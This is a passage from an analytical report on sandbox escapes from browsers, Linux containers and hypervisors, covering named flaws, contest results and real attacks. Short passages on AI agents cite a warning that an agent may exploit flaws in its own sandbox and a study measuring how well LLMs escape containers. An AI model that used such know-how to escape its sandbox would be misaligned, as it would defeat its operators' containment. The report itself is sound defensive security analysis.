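At least four of the eight let an attacker run code only inside the sandbox. ThaiCERT describes the earliest, a use-after-free in the code that handles CSS, the language that sets a page's appearance. The other three were in V8. Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-11645)* (2026) reports an out-of-bounds flaw in June. In September Google fixed a type confusion, in which V8 mistakes one kind of data for another (Help Net Security, *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*), and an out-of-bounds write (Paganini,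 *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026*, 2026).

Only one of the eight, a use-after-free in Dawn, clearly belongs to a later stage. Dawn is the part of Chrome that provides WebGPU, a newer graphics interface for web pages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026) explains that an attacker had to compromise the renderer before using the flaw. The flaw is in Chrome's own code, so it looks more like the generic escapes of earlier years than those of 2025. But SecurityWeek's *Exploited Zero-Day Among 21 Vulnerabilities Patched in Chrome* noted that Google had not shared information about the attacks when it released the fix, and the exploit may still have depended on a particular driver.

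The other three are harder to assign to a stage. SC Media's *Google releases emergency update for fifth Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild* lists a V8 flaw and one in Skia, Chrome's graphics library, among the first four of the year. The V8 flaw very likely belongs to the first stage, because V8 runs web pages' scripts in the renderer. Chrome uses Skia in both the renderer and the GPU process, so the Skia flaw could have been exploited in either. The eighth zero-day, a use-after-free in the code that handles XML, probably also affects the renderer, where Chrome parses XML from web pages.

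Most of the known zero-days therefore get an attacker only as far as the renderer. But a renderer flaw is of little use by itself, so whoever used one probably had a way out of the sandbox too. If that escape used a flaw in Windows, Android or a driver, as in 2025, a count of Chrome flaws would not include it.

These cases also provide little evidence of how well the V8 heap sandbox works. Each public notice describes a single flaw, and Google restricts access to the details until most users have updated. The attackers may have used a separate flaw to escape the heap sandbox, or a V8 flaw that the heap sandbox does not confine.

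### Browsers at Pwn2Own

Contests show more of the attack chain, because the organisers learn every flaw that a winner used. At Pwn2Own Vancouver in 2019, one team began with a web page in Edge, took over the Windows kernel and then escaped from the virtual machine running Windows. Edge did not yet use Chromium. Contestants also escaped from Firefox, once through the Windows kernel and once through a logic error.

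In 2024 the researcher Manfred Paul exploited Chrome, Edge, Safari and Firefox at a single contest, but only the Firefox attack included a sandbox escape. Both successful browser entries at the Berlin contest in 2025 exploited only the Firefox renderer. These results fit the view that escaping the sandbox has become harder than exploiting the renderer, but the prizes may also explain them. The organisers pay for a renderer exploit alone, and a researcher who also has an escape may get a better price elsewhere.

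The exception came in Berlin in May 2026, when Orange Tsai of the security company DEVCORE won $175,000 for escaping Edge's sandbox through four logic errors. Childs does not identify the components at fault, so the errors may have been in Microsoft's own additions or in Chromium, in which case Chrome had them too. On the same day, two contestants withdrew their entries against the Firefox renderer.

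### Hardening or better hiding

Less than 10 percent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025 were in browsers, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Their figures do not show how much of the fall is due to hardening and how much to attackers hiding better.

The best evidence that hardening has worked is the number of flaws attackers have to chain together. They needed three to take over an Android phone through Chrome and five to take over an iPhone with DarkSword. Undetected attacks are missing from attack counts, but they don't change the length of the known chains. The known chains could still be unrepresentative if the attackers with the shortest chains were also the best at avoiding detection.

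There is also good evidence that attackers try to avoid detection. Coruna checks whether it is running on a real iPhone before it attacks, and the suspected Russian group delivered it only to selected visitors from one region. A Turkish surveillance company that used DarkSword encrypted the exploits in transit, which makes them hard to recover from recorded network traffic. Another DarkSword user's spyware deleted crash reports that might have revealed it.

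Such tools can apparently escape notice for a long time. The newest version of iOS that Coruna attacks came out in December 2023, so the kit's developers had probably finished most of the work more than a year before Google captured any part of it. Google recovered the whole kit only after the criminal group had put it on many fake financial websites. Researchers already knew some of the flaws from other attacks, including two from a 2023 campaign that the security company Kaspersky exposed. But 11 of the 23 exploits have no CVE in Google's list, so a count based on the catalogue would miss almost half of them.

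Counts of browser zero-days also depend on how analysts categorize flaws. Charrier and colleagues attribute less than 10 percent of 90 zero-days to browsers, which is at most eight across all browsers, while ThaiCERT counts eight for Chrome alone. Charrier and colleagues probably put some of the flaws used against browsers into other categories. Zero-days in mobile operating systems rose from 9 to 15 in the same year, partly because each exploit chain needed several.

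People are still finding flaws in browsers. Arntz (2026) reports in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* that version 158 of Chrome fixed 204 security issues in November. Most such flaws are never used in a known attack.

Some attackers avoid the browser. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious image files for Samsung phones that apparently arrived through WhatsApp. A Samsung service scanned new images automatically, and the code that read them had no separate sandbox. By exploiting a single memory-corruption flaw, attackers could run code in that service and access all the photos and videos in the phone's media library.

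## Containers and the shared kernel

Chrome's developers know what a renderer has to do, so they can take away almost every other permission. A container applies the same kind of restriction to whatever program its user wants to run. NIST, the US standards agency, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with a way of packaging software. The program comes with its own libraries and settings and runs as if it had a machine to itself. Containers share the host's kernel, which lets them start quickly and use little memory but exposes the kernel to attack from inside the container.

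### How a container is built

Docker and similar tools build a container by combining several separate Linux kernel features, which SecureLayer7's *What is container security* lists as namespaces, control groups, capabilities and seccomp.

Namespaces limit what a process can see. The kernel keeps separate lists of processes, file systems and network connections, and shows each process only the lists assigned to it. A program that is process 1 in its container may be process 4,312 on the host. It cannot stop someone else's process 4,311, because that process isn't on its list.

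The kernel uses control groups to limit how much memory or processor time a group of processes can consume. This prevents one container from starving others of resources but does little to prevent it from attacking them.

Capabilities limit which privileged actions a process can perform. Unix systems traditionally gave all of these powers to the administrator account, root, and none to other accounts. Linux splits them into separate capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. A process running as root inside a container normally has only some of them.

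Seccomp limits which system calls a process may make. Before the kernel acts on a call, it runs a small filter that allows or refuses the call based on its number and simple arguments. The filter cannot follow an argument that points to data elsewhere in memory, so it can block the call that opens files but cannot allow that call only for certain file names.

NCC Group, a security company, adds mandatory access control and user namespaces to the list. Mandatory access control systems, such as AppArmor and SELinux, apply fixed rules that even root inside the container cannot change. User namespaces make root inside the container an ordinary user outside it. They also carry a risk, because a user who creates one gets full capabilities within it and can then reach kernel code that normally only root can reach.

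All these features act on ordinary processes, so CRA Guide, a guide to European product-security rules, recommends thinking of containers as process sandboxes instead of lightweight virtual machines.

### Why one kernel flaw can defeat all four

The kernel stores these restrictions in its own memory, in a record of each process's user, capabilities, namespaces and any seccomp filter. An attacker who can corrupt kernel memory can edit that record to gain every capability and the host's view of the file system. As root on the host, the attacker can then also lift the control group's limits.

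Some of the restrictions can, however, stop an attack before it succeeds. If a flaw is in a system call that the seccomp filter blocks, or in code that requires a missing capability, the attacker cannot trigger it. Namespaces and control groups seldom prevent this, because a process runs much the same kernel code whatever it can see. A container's safety therefore depends heavily on how much of the kernel its filter and capabilities leave within reach. People generally consider containers weaker than virtual machines because of the size of this exposed area, as MITRE notes.

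### Flaws in the tools that start containers

Attackers can also escape without exploiting the kernel. Before a container's program runs, another program with full rights on the host has to create the namespaces, attach the files and drop the privileges. In Docker and many other systems, that program is runc. During setup, runc handles files from the container's image, the package the container starts from, which an attacker may have prepared.

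The common error is trusting a path or file that the container controls. Suppose a privileged tool needs to write a setting to a file inside the container. It checks that the path is harmless and then opens it. Between the two steps, a process in the container replaces the file with a symbolic link that redirects the tool to a file on the host. The tool then writes to that file, and the kernel permits it because the tool has the right to do so.

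The runc flaw CVE-2019-5736 was an error of this general kind. A process in the container could overwrite the runc program file on the host, so the host ran the attacker's code as root the next time it used runc. In CVE-2024-21626, runc left open a reference to a directory on the host, and a hostile image could start its program in that directory. According to Prediction Guard, which sells AI security software, researchers disclosed this flaw together with three in BuildKit, a tool for building images, under the name "Leaky Vessels".

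In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more flaws: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. runc protects the host by covering some sensitive kernel files so that the container cannot write to them. An attacker who swapped a file or redirected a path during setup could make runc leave one of these files exposed or write to the wrong file.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many AI servers run to give containers access to graphics processors, has had similar problems. CVE-2024-0132 was a gap between checking a file and using it, which could give a hostile image access to the host's file system. The first fix was incomplete, and CVE-2025-23359 covers the part it missed. In a third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, a privileged setup program let settings from the image affect which code the program loaded.

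Most of these attacks require some control over the image or how the container starts, so a program already running in a container has fewer opportunities if it cannot start new containers. Services that build or run images from strangers are most at risk. These flaws are easier to fix than kernel flaws because an operator can replace runc without restarting the machine.

### Kernel flaws that cross the boundary

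Several recent kernel flaws let attackers escape containers without changing any process's record. They concern the page cache, the memory in which the kernel keeps copies of files that programs have recently read. If two programs read the same file, the kernel normally gives both the same copy. Containers started from the same image can therefore share cached copies of its files with each other and with the host. If a flaw lets a process alter the cached copy of a file it is only allowed to read, every other program that reads the file gets the altered version, including programs with more privileges. This can happen while all four restrictions are working, because they do not protect the shared copy.

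Dirty Pipe, a flaw made public in 2022, allowed such changes through pipes, which carry data from one program to another. The security company Corgea puts it in the same class as two flaws from 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. In all three, a shortcut meant to speed up the kernel writes to memory without properly checking that nothing else is using it.

On 29 April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in an interface through which programs use the Linux kernel's cryptographic functions. Taeyang Lee of Theori found the flaw, which had been in the kernel since 2017, using AI-assisted analysis. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), it let an ordinary user write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any file that the user could read.

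Just over a week later, on 7 May, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). The attack combines two flaws, one in code for encrypted network traffic and one in a network protocol called RxRPC. The University of Cologne warned in *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) that attackers could use it to escape from containers because all processes share the page cache. The RxRPC flaw does not require the attacker to create new namespaces, so forbidding users to create them may not be enough. The attack also works the same way every time, whereas many attacks on kernel memory depend on timing or luck and crash the machine when they fail.

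heise's *Dirty Frag* reports that Kim published before Linux distributions had updates because others had apparently released information too early. On 8 May, most distributions still had no official patch. Until one arrived, operators' main defence was to keep programs from reaching the affected code.

Docker first responded to Copy Fail by changing its seccomp filter to block the cryptographic interface that the exploit used, according to a timeline by REinject, a security blogger. That change caused a regression, so on 6 May Docker released another version that used AppArmor and SELinux instead. Dirty Frag appeared the next day and used different interfaces, so blocking the kernel module behind Copy Fail did not stop it. An operator who had allowed only the interfaces that a program needed might have been safe from both, since few programs use the interfaces involved. Corgea's list of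 affected systems includes container hosts only if they expose the relevant network interfaces to their workloads.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists nine flaws for 2026 up to early July. Eight let an ordinary user become root, and the ninth is a hypervisor flaw. All nine have public exploit code and a patch. The tracker marks two, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as actively exploited.

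An exploit that gains root on an ordinary Linux system may not escape a container, where a filter may block the vulnerable code, so the eight should not all count as container escapes. Bad Epoll is still worrying because it is in epoll, which programs use to wait for activity on many connections at once. Much server software depends on epoll, so operators can hardly block it.

A later flaw, OVSwrap, had been in the kernel for 13 years. It is in Open vSwitch, which connects virtual machines and containers to networks. Gayathri G explains in *CVE-2026-64531* (2026) that an ordinary user can exploit it even without network-administration rights on the host and when Open vSwitch is not running. The attacker can probably get the necessary rights by creating a user namespace. If so, a container that cannot create user namespaces would be much safer than an ordinary user account on the same machine.

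### Google's bounties for kernel exploits

A bounty programme that Google began in 2020 is the nearest thing to a standing experiment on the shared kernel. Slashdot's *Google's New Bug Bounties Include Their Custom Linux Kernel's Experimental Security Mitigations* describes the original version, kCTF, in which researchers connected to live systems on Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs customers' containers. They could attack any part of the service, and anyone who broke in could read a secret text, the "flag", and claim a reward.

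Google (2023) reports that it raised the programme's maximum reward to $50,000 in 2021, $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,000 that August. By June 2023 the programme had received 42 kernel exploits and paid out $1.8 million in total.

One kernel component, io_uring, accounted for 60 percent of the submissions in the last year of that period and for around $1 million in rewards. It lets a program put many read and write requests in memory shared with the kernel, instead of making a system call for each. This is faster, but it weakens seccomp. A seccomp filter can block io_uring altogether, but it does not inspect the individual requests made through it.

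Google concluded that io_uring was safe only for trusted components. Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities* reports that Google disabled it in ChromeOS and used a seccomp filter to stop Android apps from using it. Google was also working to disable it by default in one version of its container service.

The 60 percent figure is good evidence for removing code that a container does not need. But it doesn't show that removing io_uring would have prevented 60 percent of successful attacks, because researchers looked where flaws were easiest to find, and without it some would have looked elsewhere. Google's later rules support this. They disable io_uring on the newest kernel and, from Linux 6.6, also nftables, the code that filters network traffic. Google probably added nftables because researchers had been finding many flaws there too.

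In 2022 Google also began testing experimental mitigations, which are kernel changes meant to make even undiscovered flaws harder to exploit. Some researchers bypassed the mitigations, and every bypass up to June 2023 used io_uring. The mitigations may have stopped weaker exploits, but Google's announcement doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

That month Google moved the kernel part of the programme to kernelCTF, which uses three targets. An early version of the rules from Google sets them out as follows:

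| Target | What it tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Latest long-term kernel | Whether a recent kernel with less code exposed can withstand attack | $21,337, plus up to $50,000 in bonuses |
| Mitigation kernel | Whether an exploit can get past the added protections | Only for exploits that clearly bypass them |
| Container-Optimized OS | The kernel configuration that Google's container service uses | $21,000, or $10,500 if the exploit needs user namespaces or io_uring |

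The bonuses for the first target are $10,000 for an exploit that works in at least 90 percent of runs, $20,000 for one that does not need user namespaces and $20,000 for a flaw that was still unknown and unfixed. Google rarely updates the mitigation kernel, so researchers can use known flaws and focus on the protections. One protection places data in randomly chosen areas of memory, which makes it harder for an attacker exploiting a use-after-free to get new data into the space that the kernel has just freed. Because an exploit might occasionally succeed by luck, Google accepts only those that work at least 70 percent of the time.

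That protection would probably not have helped against Copy Fail or Dirty Frag. Neither attack requires the attacker to predict where the kernel will put an object, because the kernel itself writes to the wrong page.

The number of kernelCTF successes is a poor measure of the number of exploitable flaws. Google rewards only the first exploit for each version of the long-term kernel and replaces that version every two to four weeks, so ten researchers with ten different flaws might produce one payment. The rules also describe the basic attack as an ordinary user becoming root, which is easier than escaping from a container with a strict seccomp filter. Google's higher rewards for exploits that avoid user namespaces and io_uring partly correct for this, because a hardened container may allow neither.

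### Whether a hardened container is enough

Several large companies advise against treating a container as a strong boundary. Aqua Security, which sells container security products, quotes a warning from Google against doing so, and Dan Walsh of the Linux company Red Hat says, "Containers do not contain." A passage quoted by raesene (2022), a blogger on container security, gives Microsoft's position that Windows containers provide a security boundary only when a hypervisor isolates them. For AI agents that write and run code, NVIDIA recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel by using a full virtual machine, a microVM or a container that runs inside one.

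The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC wants organisations to always run agents in sandboxes and to use several layers of isolation. The advice also ranks ways of isolating an agent's computing, from no isolation to dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that an agent may find and exploit flaws in its own sandbox, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the NCSC wants robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses. By that standard, an ordinary container would be too weak to be the only barrier around a high-risk agent, and a hypervisor is the obvious second layer.

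An essay at longform.social argues that such warnings lead people to dismiss containers too quickly. It accepts that an attacker with a kernel exploit can escape a container in cases where they could not escape a virtual machine, and that flaws such as CVE-2019-5736 and CVE-2024-21626 affected correctly configured containers. But it argues that containers are still worth securing, and that a hardened configuration strongly isolates people who distrust each other, though Docker's default settings do not.

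There are precedents for relying on containers. Wheeler (2014) argued in *Cloud Security* that a cloud does not need hardware virtualization. *How GOV.UK PaaS meets the NCSC Cloud Security Principles* describes a British government platform that used containers to keep its users' applications apart. But those users were public bodies, which had much less reason to attack one another than strangers on a commercial cloud do.

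The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises putting tasks that need the same level of security on the same host and using virtual machines to separate the groups. If a container fails, the attacker then reaches only workloads of similar sensitivity. For language models, *Agentic AI and Security (2025)* recommends using controlled containers and ensuring that no task combines access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that escapes from such a container may find little worth stealing if the host holds no other secrets.

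Hardened containers are easiest to justify when the code inside is merely buggy or the host holds little of value. They are harder to justify against a skilled attacker who can keep trying, because no filter can block the system calls that the program itself needs. In early May 2026, an operator whose containers could reach the vulnerable kernel code behind Dirty Frag had no second boundary while waiting for a patch. An attacker in a virtual machine could have become root in the guest but would still have needed a hypervisor flaw to reach the host.

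*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) notes that the biggest providers of AI computing typically use microVMs or gVisor, which add a layer of software between a program and the host's kernel. Much of the open-source software for AI agents still uses standard Docker containers, because they are fast and compatible with existing tools.

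## Hypervisors and virtual machines

An attacker who becomes root in a virtual machine still needs to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware to reach the host. Both researchers and real attackers have repeatedly escaped through hypervisors.

### How a processor runs a guest

A guest's programs and kernel run directly on the real processor, at nearly full speed. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, explains how Linux's hypervisor, KVM, does this on AMD processors. KVM first fills in a control block, an area of memory that describes the guest. One part holds the contents of the guest's registers, where the processor keeps the values it is working on. The other part lists the actions that the guest may not complete by itself. KVM then executes a special instruction that makes the processor save the host's state, load the guest's and start running the guest's code.

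The guest runs until it tries one of the listed actions or until the host needs the processor back. The processor then stops the guest and returns control to KVM, an event called a VM exit. KVM looks up the reason for the exit, does whatever a real machine would have done in response and restarts the guest.

The guest's kernel divides memory among its programs using its own page tables, which translate each program's addresses into what the guest treats as physical addresses. The hypervisor keeps a second set of tables that translates those into real physical addresses, and the processor applies both. The guest can therefore reach only the memory that the hypervisor has given it, regardless of what it writes in its own tables.

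As with a system call, the hypervisor has to interpret details that the guest chose, and its programmers may not have expected them.

### Why simulated devices hold most of the code

A guest can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the host's help to save a file, because it must not control the real disk. Its kernel puts a request in memory and notifies a simulated disk, which causes a VM exit. Code on the host reads the request, finds the relevant part of the guest's disk image, copies the data and reports that the job is done. Simulated network cards, graphics cards and USB controllers work similarly. Each imitates hardware with many commands and modes, and must handle requests that no ordinary driver would send.

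KVM leaves most of this work to a separate program, traditionally QEMU, which runs as an ordinary process on the host, with one process for each virtual machine. Wilhelm thinks this was a wise design, because by 2021 the large majority of disclosed flaws related to KVM were in QEMU and its devices, as were all the public exploits. The host can restrict a QEMU process much as Chrome restricts a renderer.

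The part of KVM inside the kernel is much smaller than QEMU, but nothing confines it, so an attacker who takes it over controls the host immediately. Wilhelm adds that a flaw in it may work against many clouds. Large providers probably replace or heavily modify QEMU, but they have less reason to change KVM.

### VENOM

On 13 May 2015, the security company CrowdStrike disclosed a flaw it named VENOM in QEMU's simulated floppy disk controller, which few guests needed by then. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* traces the mistake through the code.

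A guest sends commands to the controller one byte at a time. QEMU stores the bytes in a 512-byte buffer and uses a counter to track where the next one goes. The first byte identifies the command, which determines how many more bytes QEMU should expect. When they have all arrived, QEMU carries out the command and resets the counter to zero.

QEMU did not check whether the counter had passed 512. It relied on each command to reset the counter in time, and 30 of the 32 commands did so immediately. One of the other two waited 20 milliseconds before the reset, and QEMU kept accepting bytes during the wait. The other did not reset the counter at all if the guest chose certain parameters. With either command, a guest could keep sending bytes until QEMU wrote past the end of the buffer and overwrote the host memory that followed it.

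The flaw affected VirtualBox as well as Xen and KVM, which both used QEMU's devices. VMware's products and Microsoft's Hyper-V were not affected. CIRCL warned that an attacker could trigger the flaw even where floppy emulation was not available, so operators could not rely on leaving the drive out of a virtual machine.

Early accounts differed on how much an attacker would gain. On the day of the disclosure, Rapid7's *How Poisonous is VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) to your Virtual Environments?* (2015) warned that an attacker in one virtual machine could compromise the host and read the data of others. But the official CVE description, which GCVE (2015) reproduces, lists a crash of the guest as the definite result and running code only as a possibility.

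Any such code would have run inside the QEMU process, so what it could do depended on how the operator had set up the host. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that Ubuntu's standard management software ran QEMU under a special user account and confined it with AppArmor, an access-control system also used to restrict containers. An attacker on such a host would probably have needed a second flaw to reach other guests. If QEMU ran with full administrator rights, VENOM alone could have been enough.

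### Escapes at hacking contests

Simulated devices had failed before VENOM. In 2009, Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity presented Cloudburst, an escape from a VMware virtual machine through its simulated graphics card.

Pwn2Own had its first virtual machine escapes in March 2017, both from VMware Workstation, a program that runs virtual machines on a desktop computer. *The Results* (Childs, 2017) describes how a team from 360 Security started from a web page and exploited Microsoft's Edge browser, then the Windows kernel in the guest, and finally VMware. The demonstration took 90 seconds, according to eWeek's *Trend Micro Awards $823,000 in Prizes at Pwn2Own Hacking Competition*, but the team would not say how long the research had taken. A team from Tencent Security also escaped, using different flaws.

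Both teams exploited uninitialized memory, where a program uses memory before storing anything in it and so acts on leftover data. The Pwnie Awards' *The 2017 Pwnie Nominee For Epic Achievement* (2017) places 360 Security's flaw in VMware's simulated graphics card. Tencent's was in the simulated USB controller. VMware's advisory, quoted in eWeek, lists the USB flaw as also affecting ESXi, the hypervisor that companies install directly on their servers.

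Nobody exploited ESXi at Pwn2Own until May 2025, when Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs SG did so with a single integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025). Corentin Bayet exploited ESXi the next day using two flaws, one of which an earlier contestant had already used. Contestants also escaped from Workstation and from VirtualBox, Oracle's desktop hypervisor, although one attempt on VirtualBox failed (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025).

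Thach returned in May 2026 and broke ESXi again. This time the exploit continued from the hypervisor into a second virtual machine, which earned a bonus that brought the prize to $200,000. VMware (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-47876, an out-of-bounds write in the simulated network card. The company fixed it on 29 July, 74 days after the contest. Earlier on the day Thach succeeded, Giuseppe Calì had tried for the same $200,000 but could not get an exploit working in time.

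| Contest | Hypervisor | Flaw used for the escape | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | VMware Workstation | Uninitialized memory in the simulated graphics card | $105,000, including flaws in Edge and Windows |
| 2017 | VMware Workstation | Uninitialized memory in the simulated USB controller, with a memory leak | $100,000, including a flaw in Windows |
| 2025 | VMware ESXi | Integer overflow | $150,000 |
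| 2025 | VMware ESXi | Integer overflow, with an already known flaw | $112,500 |
| 2025 | VMware Workstation | Buffer overflow | $80,000 |
| 2025 | VirtualBox | Gap between checking a value and using it | $70,000, including a flaw in Windows |
| 2025 | VirtualBox | Out-of-bounds write | $40,000 |
| 2026 | VMware ESXi | Out-of-bounds write in the simulated network card | $200,000, including the bonus |

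The contest has had at least one other escape, in 2019, when a team got from a web page to the host. Two people broke ESXi within two days in 2025, and one of them did so again a year later, which suggests that its clean record before 2025 owed something to a lack of attempts or of suitable exploits.

The prize for Hyper-V went unclaimed in 2026, since the results that Childs published for each day include no attempt on it.

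Nobody attempted KVM either, probably because Pwn2Own offered $50,000 for an escape while Google's own programme offered up to $250,000. Hyunwoo Kim, who published Dirty Frag, took part in Berlin but attacked Red Hat's version of Linux, for $5,000, and submitted a KVM escape to Google.

### Flaws in KVM itself

Wilhelm's 2021 article describes an escape from KVM that needed no flaw in QEMU or a similar program. As far as Wilhelm knew, it was the first such escape to be publicly documented. The escape used nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. To support this, KVM has to imitate the processor's virtualization instructions for the guest, which requires complicated code.

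Before starting a nested guest, a guest prepares a control block, as KVM does for an ordinary guest. The guest could put unsafe values in this block, so KVM checks the contents before using them. The flawed version of KVM checked the block in the guest's memory and then copied it. A guest with two processors could use one to start the nested guest and the other to change the block between the check and the copy.

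The change caused KVM to mix up the state of the nested guest with that of the guest that had started it. As a result, the processor could keep using a permission table after KVM had freed the table's memory. When the host reused that memory, the guest could gain access to special registers that control the real processor. Wilhelm needed several more weeks to turn this access into a reliable way to run code on the host.

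Few real systems were at risk, because the flaw became exploitable only with a change in Linux 5.10 and Wilhelm found it about five months later. Others found similar mistakes in the same feature. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-3656* and *CVE-2021-3653* describe two more places where KVM failed to check part of the control block on AMD processors. Either could let a nested guest read and write the host's memory. Red Hat's systems had nested virtualization off by default at the time, but standard KVM had it on.

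Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced the June 2024 launch of kvmCTF, a bounty programme for KVM, which Google depends on for both Android and its cloud. Participants book time on a guest in Google's lab and try to attack the host, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape in New KVM Bug Bounty*. Unlike Pwn2Own, the programme covers only new flaws in KVM's kernel code, so an escape through one of QEMU's devices would not qualify.

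### Three KVM escapes in 2026

The best-documented result of kvmCTF is Januscape, which Kim published in July 2026. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). The flaw had been in Linux since August 2010 and affected both Intel and AMD processors.

Januscape also depends on nested virtualization. A guest inside a guest needs three translations from a program's address to a real memory location, but the processor can apply only two sets of page tables. KVM therefore merges two of the sets into one, using code written before processors could translate guest addresses themselves. The Hacker News (2026) explains that KVM reused existing tables to save work, but chose them only by address, not type. It could therefore pick a table meant for a different purpose, which corrupted its records of which table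 belonged where.

Usually the host's kernel detects the damage and shuts down, which also stops every guest on the machine. More rarely, KVM frees a table and then writes to the same memory after the kernel has reallocated it. The attacker controls where this write lands but not what it contains. Kim reports having used it to gain full control of the host, but withheld that exploit and published only a program that crashes the host.

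To exploit Januscape, an attacker needs root in the guest, which most cloud customers have in the machines they rent, and a host that offers nested virtualization. In *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, Arnold (2026) tells customers they are safe if their provider does not offer nested virtualization. Turning it off also protects hosts that have no fix yet, but customers who use the feature lose it.

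The fix was one line of code, but it was slow to reach users. Linux's developers merged it on 19 June and released corrected kernels on 4 July. On 11 July, five days after Kim's disclosure, Arnold still listed the fix as pending for every release of Ubuntu. Anyone who understood the change on 19 June had more than three weeks to attack Ubuntu hosts, although the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks.

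Kim published two other KVM escapes that summer. The first, ITScape, came out in June. It affects computers with ARM processors and does not need nested virtualization. Kim explains in *ITScape* that the flaw is a race condition, where the outcome depends on the timing of two operations, in the code that simulates an interrupt controller. This component passes signals from devices to the processor. KVM simulates it and a few other devices in the kernel for speed, so the usual separation between KVM and its simulated devices did not help. The flaw was about two years old.

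The other, Zapscape, is a use-after-free in the same page-table code as Januscape but has a different cause. The bug had been there since July 2020, and developers fixed it on 21 July 2026. Kim writes in *Zapscape* that it threatens Intel machines only when the host offers its guests two particular table formats. The Hacker News mentions another use-after-free in this code, fixed in May, making three in about three months.

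Kim demonstrated ITScape and Zapscape on simulated processors, not in a working cloud, and ITScape's public version relies on a program on the host for some of the setup. An attacker would have to adapt both to the target's kernel and settings. Kim does not expect this to be difficult and claims to have a version of ITScape that works in practice. Even without that version, the three escapes are good evidence that KVM's core had exploitable flaws that almost everyone had missed.

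### Attacks on VMware's customers

On 4 March 2025, VMware fixed three flaws that Microsoft's threat researchers had reported and that attackers were already using to escape from virtual machines. As with a browser, the attackers had to get through several layers. VMware's ESXi hypervisor runs a process called VMX for each virtual machine, which handles many of the machine's simulated devices. ESXi confines that process in a sandbox.

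| Flaw | Where it was | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22226 | File sharing between guest and host | Leaked contents of VMX's memory |
| CVE-2025-22224 | The interface for fast communication with the host | Code running in VMX |
| CVE-2025-22225 | ESXi itself | A way out of VMX's sandbox and into the kernel |

An attacker also needs administrator rights in the guest, as GCVE (2025) notes for CVE-2025-22224. Thach reached a second guest in 2026 with only one flaw, so the sandbox around VMX does not always add a step. VMX handles devices whose speed is not critical, but a network card usually needs to be fast. If ESXi simulates the card in the kernel, a flaw there would bypass VMX.

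VMware's owner, Broadcom, shared no details of the attacks at the time. More came out after the security company Huntress stopped an intrusion in December 2025. The attackers had probably entered through a company's VPN, which its staff use to connect from outside, and had taken over an administrator account for the whole Windows network. They then ran a toolkit to escape from a virtual machine to ESXi. Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* concludes "with moderate confidence" that the toolkit used the three flaws from March.

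The toolkit supported 155 builds of ESXi, from version 5.1 to 8.0. For each build, its developers had recorded 17 positions in memory that the exploit needed. The exploit would fail on any other build. Once on the host, the attackers could install a backdoor that Huntress calls VSOCKpuppet. Guests communicate with the backdoor through a direct channel to the hypervisor, so the traffic never crosses a network where a firewall could inspect it. The toolkit also restored the settings it had changed.

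The evidence that the toolkit existed long before the fix is good but incomplete. A folder name in one component includes the date 2 November 2023, 16 months before VMware's announcement. The component only sends commands to the backdoor and contains no exploit, so the date does not prove that the escape worked by then. But the name of a parent folder refers to an escape through the same communication interface as CVE-2025-22224. Mishcon de Reya's *VMware ESXi zero-day exploits* (2026) mentions other timestamps from February 2024, which would still put the work more than a year ahead of the fix. Chinese text in the toolkit suggests that its developers worked in a Chinese-speaking region. One folder name translates as "All version escape - delivery", so they may have been building it for someone else.

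Attackers kept using these flaws after the fix. *Espionage campaign delivers VSOCKpuppet malware to Telco in Southeast Asia* (2026), by the telecommunications regulator IMDA, reports that attackers broke into a web server at a telecommunications company in Southeast Asia in February 2026. According to the report, they escaped from the server's virtual machine, probably through the same three flaws, and installed the same backdoor on the host. That month the US agency CISA warned that ransomware groups were exploiting CVE-2025-22225, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns VMware ESXi Vulnerability Is Being Exploited in Ransomware Campaigns* (2026). The fix was almost a year old by then, so an up-to-date host would have been safe from these flaws.

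### Why researchers have shown more escapes than attackers

Researchers developed at least 14 of the escapes described here, counting Cloudburst, the contest entries and the four KVM exploits. The attacks on VMware's customers involved one exploit chain, which several groups may have used. The difference is large, even though the figures measure slightly different things, since an attacker can use one chain against hundreds of victims while a contestant uses it once on stage. The figures also leave out escapes that nobody has described publicly.

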